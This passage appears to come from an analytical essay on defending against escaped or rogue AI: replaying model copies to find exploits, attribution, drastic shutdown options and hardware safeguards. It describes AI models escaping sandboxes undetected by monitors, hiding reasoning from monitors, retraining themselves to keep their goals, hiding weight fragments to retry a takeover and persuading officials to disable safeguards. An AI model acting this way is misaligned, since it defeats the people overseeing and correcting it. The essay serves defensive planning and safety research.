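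A developer could try to discard every replay in which the copy shows suspicion. If that happens in 96% of replays, a thousand replays leave 40. An input that fails in all 40 could still have a true success rate as high as 7%. If replays are free, the developer can make up for the loss by running 25 times as many. The harder problem is that the remaining 4% may be unusual situations, so an exploit that works in them may not work elsewhere.

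Defenders might be able to exploit an escaped model's suspicion that it is being tested. If a hint of a test makes the model behave, they could try to plant such hints where it will read them. But peralice put the hint at the start of the prompt, where outsiders can't write. An agent that has run freely for weeks also has good reason to think that nobody is testing it. And an agent that decides its surroundings are simulated may become more aggressive.

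Reading the copy's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to detect suspicion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives an example from AISI's tests. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the same student about six minutes. A copy with this ability could also consider whether it is in a test without writing that down, which makes the measurements inside the network more important.

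### The escaped model can study itself

The escaped agent has its own weights, so it can run a second copy of itself, look for inputs that stop the copy, and fix the weaknesses it finds. It also has access to its current notes, tools and plans, which the developer has to guess.

An escaped model would probably have much less compute than its developer, at least at first. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a security exercise which found that a rogue AI assistant could set up enough unmonitored cloud computing at its company to run about one copy of a frontier model. A developer running 10,000 copies can do a year of one copy's work in about 53 minutes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a review of four AI companies early in the year that their agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable unauthorized operation from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined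 effort to shut it down. That finding covers only operations inside the companies, and METR expected it to change within months. An agent outside is harder to find, and it can gain compute by earning money or breaking into more machines.

Repairing a flaw usually takes less work than finding it, as the ring attack on KataGo showed, but in that case the researchers had told KataGo's developers what to repair. An escaped model would first have to find the flaw on its own, and the developer would have the full advantage of its extra compute in that search. A secret exploit is therefore fairly safe from repair until someone uses it. After that, any surviving instance that noticed what happened can warn the others, so the developer would do best to wait to use the exploit until it can reach every instance it knows of at once.

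The agent has two ways to repair a flaw: retraining itself or writing itself a warning. Retraining takes many more processors than running one copy, and an agent that wants to keep its goals may be reluctant to try it because training could change them. A warning needs no extra processors, but AISI's replays suggest that such warnings are unreliable. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an instruction in its own summary not to, so an agent might write down that a certain message is a trap and still fall for it.

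### From an hour after the escape to a retrained model

An hour after the escape, the developer's copy and the escaped agent barely differ, and the developer has a complete record of what the agent was doing when it left. But at the rate assumed earlier, the developer has only had time for 6,000 replays. If one input in 100,000 triggers a flaw, the chance of finding such an input is 6% within an hour, 76% within a day and nearly 100% within a month.

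Few developers would know of the escape within an hour. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, in the incidents reported by early August 2026, companies and testers took at least several days to detect the behavior, and in some cases weeks or months. Anthropic has since built monitors that block such actions as they happen, and found that they reliably catch the behavior seen in its own incidents. Even with an early alarm, the developer would mostly have to rely on exploits it had found before the escape.

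After a month, the developer could have run about four million replays, but on copies whose memories are a month old. An exploit that depends on the agent's situation on the day it escaped will probably fail. To find one that lasts, the developer could give the copies many different notes, tools and tasks and keep only the exploits that work in nearly every case. Similarly, Kellin Pelrine's way of beating Go programs still worked when the opponent changed because it didn't depend on the opponent's exact replies.

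If the escaped model has retrained itself, the developer's copy is only a surrogate for it. The developer could retrain copies in several ways that the escaped model might have chosen, and look for exploits that work on every copy. The KataGo researchers got their attack working again after an update, but they could download the new version. A developer would have to recover the new weights from a server that the escaped model had used, much as Ukraine recovers weights from wreckage.

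A developer that has deleted its copy of the model still has the transcripts, the training data and perhaps earlier versions. The earlier versions are probably the best surrogates. Training the model again would cost about as much as the first time and would produce a similar model with somewhat different weights. The developer could find possible exploits in the transcripts but couldn't test them without a model to run.

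If the copy is locked away, as OpenAI's research model is, the developer can regain full use of it after a delay. How much the delay matters depends on when it comes. A week spent getting approvals and building an isolated laboratory would use up the period when the copy most closely matches the escaped agent.

### Whether to keep a usable copy

A developer that deletes its copy of the weights after an escape loses its means of studying the escaped agent without affecting the agent, which has its own copy. The developer's copy is also useful for more than finding exploits. Defenders could use it to generate samples of the model's writing and train a classifier on them to recognize the agent when it visits a decoy. Investigators also need the copy to find out what went wrong. For example, replays led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of its own incidents.

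Before any escape, the balance of benefits and risks in keeping a copy of the weights is less favorable. Each stored copy is another target for theft, and a thief would get a dangerous model that may lack the public version's safeguards. Running the copy is also risky. All the incidents that Transformer describes arose while people were testing what models can do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies open internet access and the disabling of some safety filters as the conditions behind the GitHub attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

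Weak isolation would make this worse. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected by a monitor of its actions in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was under 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. A copy of a model that has already escaped might refuse less often. It might also share the escaped agent's aims and mislead the people studying it, for example by pretending that a harmless message stops it.

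A developer can avoid most of this danger by running only replays, as AISI did, in which nobody carries out the actions that the copy proposes. It could keep the weights encrypted, require several people to unlock them, and prepare an isolated laboratory where it practices these replays in advance. That would preserve most of the benefit of a usable copy without leaving it running, though people reading its output would still have to be wary of what they read.

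The developer would also have to decide what to do with exploits it finds before an escape. Normally it would fix the underlying flaws, since criminals could use them against its customers. If it leaves one unfixed for emergencies, it has a way to stop an escaped agent in the first hour, but every customer's agent has the same weakness. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the harmful flaws and keep only an input that makes the model stop safely. Even then, an outsider could shut down customers' agents if the input leaked, and the escaped model could also find the input itself.

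## An AI opponent of which defenders have no copy

A developer whose model has escaped knows which weights to load, but many people who face a hostile AI would not. Their opponent could be a rival state's secret system, a successor trained by an escaped AI, or a mixed group of agents of unknown origin. In each case, defenders need *attribution*, which means finding out who or what is behind an attack, before they can fetch the right copy or choose a good surrogate.

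### Who is attacking?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND held over two months from spring 2025. All four used the same scenario, Robot Insurgency, and the players acted as senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

In the first half of the game, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

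The players' choices in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess would have had serious consequences, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week.

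The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever the attacker is. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

These were discussions among a few dozen people, so they show what officials might want in such a crisis, not whether any of it would work. The scenario also made attribution easy, because the organizers announced the answer after a week. Hugging Face waited about as long to learn whose agents had attacked it, and it found out only because OpenAI discovered the evidence in its own files. If the agents had no owner, nobody could come forward with such evidence.

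Even the organizers' answer, "uncontrolled AI agents," would not have been enough to search for exploits. A president could use it to decide whether to call Beijing, but researchers need to know which model the agents run on, and preferably which version and scaffold. The players wanted the means to trace agents to their origin and to capture and analyze copies of them. Many noted that most people who could do this work are at private companies.

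Suppose defenders have prepared an exploit for each of three suspected models. Each exploit works half the time on the model it was made for and 5% of the time on any other model. If the defenders think one model is 60% likely and use its exploit, they succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. If better evidence makes them 90% sure, the probability rises to about 46%. If the attacker is not one of the three models, the probability is 5% regardless of how sure the defenders are.

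### What access remains

Defenders have the least access to a rival state's secret system. They can't run it, query it or reset it, and its operators can change it at any time. Defenders can watch what it does in operations, and they may recover part of it if the state puts it into weapons. The same country's public models could serve as surrogates, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the secret system resembles them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing for such rivals by making America's AI industry more resilient and by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as they evolve.

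If an escaped AI trains a successor, the original developer may still have the escaped AI's weights. A successor that learned from the escaped AI's outputs may share some of its flaws. The developer could also train models similar to the likely successor and practice finding exploits in them, as it could with likely versions of an escaped model that retrains itself.

This opponent may also take longer to appear than the others. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an escaped AI would have to make sure its successor shared its goals, which is the alignment problem that human developers have not solved. The AI might decide that this is too risky and simply try to survive. Training a successor would also need so much computing power that a cloud provider or a power company might notice.

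When a group's agents run on different models, defenders may be able to get copies of some of them. If an agent runs on a public model, defenders can download or query that model. But no single copy represents the whole group. Suppose 600 of 1,000 agents run on one model, and defenders find an input that stops all 600. If the other 400 double in number every day, the group is back to 1,000 in about 32 hours, and the exploit no longer works on any of them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes swarms of this kind, spread over cloud servers and household devices, as hard to eradicate even though each agent is unsophisticated.

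### Substitutes for a copy

Defenders without a copy of the AI can try to compensate in five ways, which differ in the resources they require and in what they reveal to the opponent.

| Substitute | Main cost | What the opponent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on surrogates | computing time | nothing, if the machines are private |
| Logs of past encounters | the damage suffered in those encounters | nothing |
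| A model trained to imitate the opponent | a large number of logs, and computing time | nothing |
| Theft of the weights | a spying or hacking operation, and the risk of escalation | that its weaknesses are no longer private, if it notices |
| Live probes | real systems or decoys within its reach | which weaknesses the defenders are looking for |

Surrogates work best when the exploit relies on something many AIs share. Traps that researchers developed on one public model often misled other models, but the cyclic adversary, which was trained against KataGo, won only a few percent of its games against other Go programs.

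Logs record the real opponent, but only in situations that happened to come up. Hugging Face's attack log held about 17,000 events. If a flaw appears in one event in 100,000, a log of that size has about a 16% chance of containing at least one example. If ten victims of the same AI pooled logs of this size, the chance would be 82%, but they would first have to attribute all ten attacks to that AI.

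Defenders could train a model on such logs to predict the opponent's next action, then query and reset it like a real copy. But small errors add up, and a model that predicts each action correctly 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of predicting 100 actions without a mistake. The model would also probably fail to reproduce the behavior that defenders most want to find. Rings of stones are rare in ordinary Go, so a program trained on ordinary games to imitate KataGo might not misjudge them the way KataGo did. It might instead have flaws of its own, and researchers could spend months on an exploit that beats only the imitation.

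Stealing the weights would give defenders a real copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their weights unless a government helps the companies. A state could therefore probably steal weights from a private developer, but a rival's secret project would have government protection. Investigators who seize the server running an escaped AI's successor may find its weights there, or only a scaffold that sends requests to a model elsewhere. If that model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can stop the agent without an exploit by closing the account.

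Defenders can learn how the opponent itself reacts to a new situation only by probing it live. Each failed probe may alert it, so when working exploits are rare, defenders have little chance of finding one before it notices. An opponent that recognizes a probe can also deliberately mislead them with its reaction.

Logs and other substitutes for query access can reduce the number of probes. In the earlier example, defenders with twenty surrogate exploits succeeded about 21% of the time against a target that failed attempts could alert. Suppose they learn from logs that the opponent has already met the conditions for half of the useless exploits and didn't fail. About ten exploits remain, each with nearly a 10% chance of working, and the defenders now succeed about a third of the time.

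### One decisive try or many small ones

All of these substitutes require time and some failed attempts, and a decisive conflict may not allow for either. In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research nonprofit, argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". In his view, they can learn from weaker AIs, but once an AI is able to kill everyone, a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it.

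Yudkowsky was writing about building AI safely, but his argument also applies to fighting an AI. Defenders can practice only in encounters they survive. An AI that could win a decisive conflict is more capable than the ones they practiced against, and it may behave differently because it knows it could win.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications begun in 1929. French commanders had studied the First World War carefully. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, leaving time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. Some readers dispute parts of this history, including what the line was for, but most accept that the example supports his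 point.

Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that an army gets repeated attempts at a war because it learns from each of the many small fights within it. France could tolerate losing many skirmishes but not losing the war, and everything it tried between 1929 and 1940 amounted to a single attempt.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) had already questioned whether such a decisive moment has to come. People can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and they might catch AIs attempting a takeover and study what happened. The paper also argues that people should try to keep any single AI from becoming strong enough to win alone. If several AIs then seized power separately, six months between incidents might let people recover fully from one before the next began, but a few days would probably be too short.

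Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that the two sides disagree mostly about whether people would learn enough, soon enough. Yudkowsky accepts that small encounters teach something, and his critics accept that some failures are final. One commenter expresses the disagreement as a condition on how fast the danger has to fall.

Suppose the defenders' chance of a fatal defeat is 1/2 in the first encounter, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. They are learning steadily, but their chance of surviving n encounters is

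(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which is 1% after 99 encounters and keeps falling toward zero. If they learn faster, so that the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they survive n encounters with probability (n + 2)/(2n + 2). This never falls below 50%, however many encounters follow. Whether many small encounters are good news therefore depends on how much each one teaches, and nobody has measured that for conflicts with AI.

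Several commenters add that an AI attempting a takeover may also get only one try. Germany's plan for 1940 succeeded on its only attempt, so an attacker with one chance can still win. But an AI that fails may get another chance. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program detects that the emergency measures are ending, it reassembles the AI, which now knows why its first attempt failed.

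Small encounters can also use up exploits, since testing one on the opponent may get it repaired, as the poker professionals found against Libratus.

### Stopping an AI without an exploit

Defenders may not need an exploit. Hugging Face shut out its intruder by repairing its servers and replacing stolen credentials, without knowing which model it faced. Any AI needs computers, electricity and usually a network, and defenders can take these away.

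Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most a single data center. The next class includes shutting down groups of data centers, dividing or disabling networks, and recalling robots. The most severe measures cut power and industrial production over wide areas, which could deprive billions of people of food, water or medical care. He proposes using each class only when the AI is doing about as much harm as the measure would.

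The mild measures require defenders to know where the AI is running. That is often easier to find out than how it thinks, but an AI that has spread to millions of household devices is not running in any one place. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) therefore examines three drastic options that could work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

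The first option is to set off nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, a pulse puts about 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding, which many data centers resemble, weakens the field tenfold. Each warhead would expose only about 100,000 square kilometers to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. It could also cripple the power grids that people need while the AI survived on shielded machines. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

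The second option is to shut down the internet, for which he considers three methods:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Names.** Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
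- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work.

Each method would slow the AI's spread but leave existing copies running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they exist only as ideas. A hunter/killer with enough freedom to win might escape control, but tight restrictions might make it lose. However, defenders could give it whole data centers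 to run on, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

Digital vermin wouldn't need any information about the rogue AI, but a hunter would have to recognize it in order to delete it. A copy of the AI, or even a good set of logs, would help with that.

Vermeer left local measures out of his study, but he expects cutting power to a region or a cluster of data centers would usually be better than a pulse if defenders know where the AI is. The Robot Insurgency players were unsure the government could do even this. They didn't know which systems to switch off first or whether the companies that run them could do it quickly. Some wanted manufacturers to build physical shutdown switches into robots.

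None of these measures guarantees that the AI will be gone when the power comes back. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. He thinks the only sure method is to keep at least some of the restrictions in place indefinitely, though replacing the affected computers and networks would come close. Both would be enormously expensive. An exploit that stopped the AI and harmed nothing else would be far cheaper, so defenders would still have good reason to look for one while the power was off.

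### Safeguards that don't depend on the opponent

Gruetzemacher also proposes preparing infrastructure in advance, so that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits instead of outsmarting a superintelligence. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorization from equipment under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power plants could have manual shutdown controls that no software can override, and restarting them could require two people on site.

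He builds on work by RAND, which illustrates the approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to keep their messages from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message that they never use again. If m is the message and k the key, both written as strings of zeros and ones, Alice sends

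c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ means "change each digit of m wherever k has a one". For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced c, and all keys were equally likely. Seeing c therefore tells AIvan nothing except the length of the message, and greater intelligence doesn't help.

This protects only the message, so AIvan could still steal the key or block the channel. Alice and Bob also have to exchange a new key in person whenever they run out. Most proposed safeguards are less mathematically certain. A robot's authorization check is only as reliable as the factory that built it, and Gruetzemacher concedes that listing everything society would have to protect would be a large and continuing task for many experts.

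Unlike an exploit, a safeguard of this kind doesn't require attribution. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on RAND's proposal, notes that defenses that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work when the AI is obeying a hostile state, a criminal or a company trying to seize power.

An AI that can't break a safeguard may try to persuade someone to disable it. RAND expects persuasion to be unreliable and to risk exposing the AI, and suggests requiring several people to approve important actions. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of three officials, and they decide independently, it has a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. If the same argument works on all of them or none of them, the chance is still 20%, so it would help to choose people who work apart and have different loyalties and fears.
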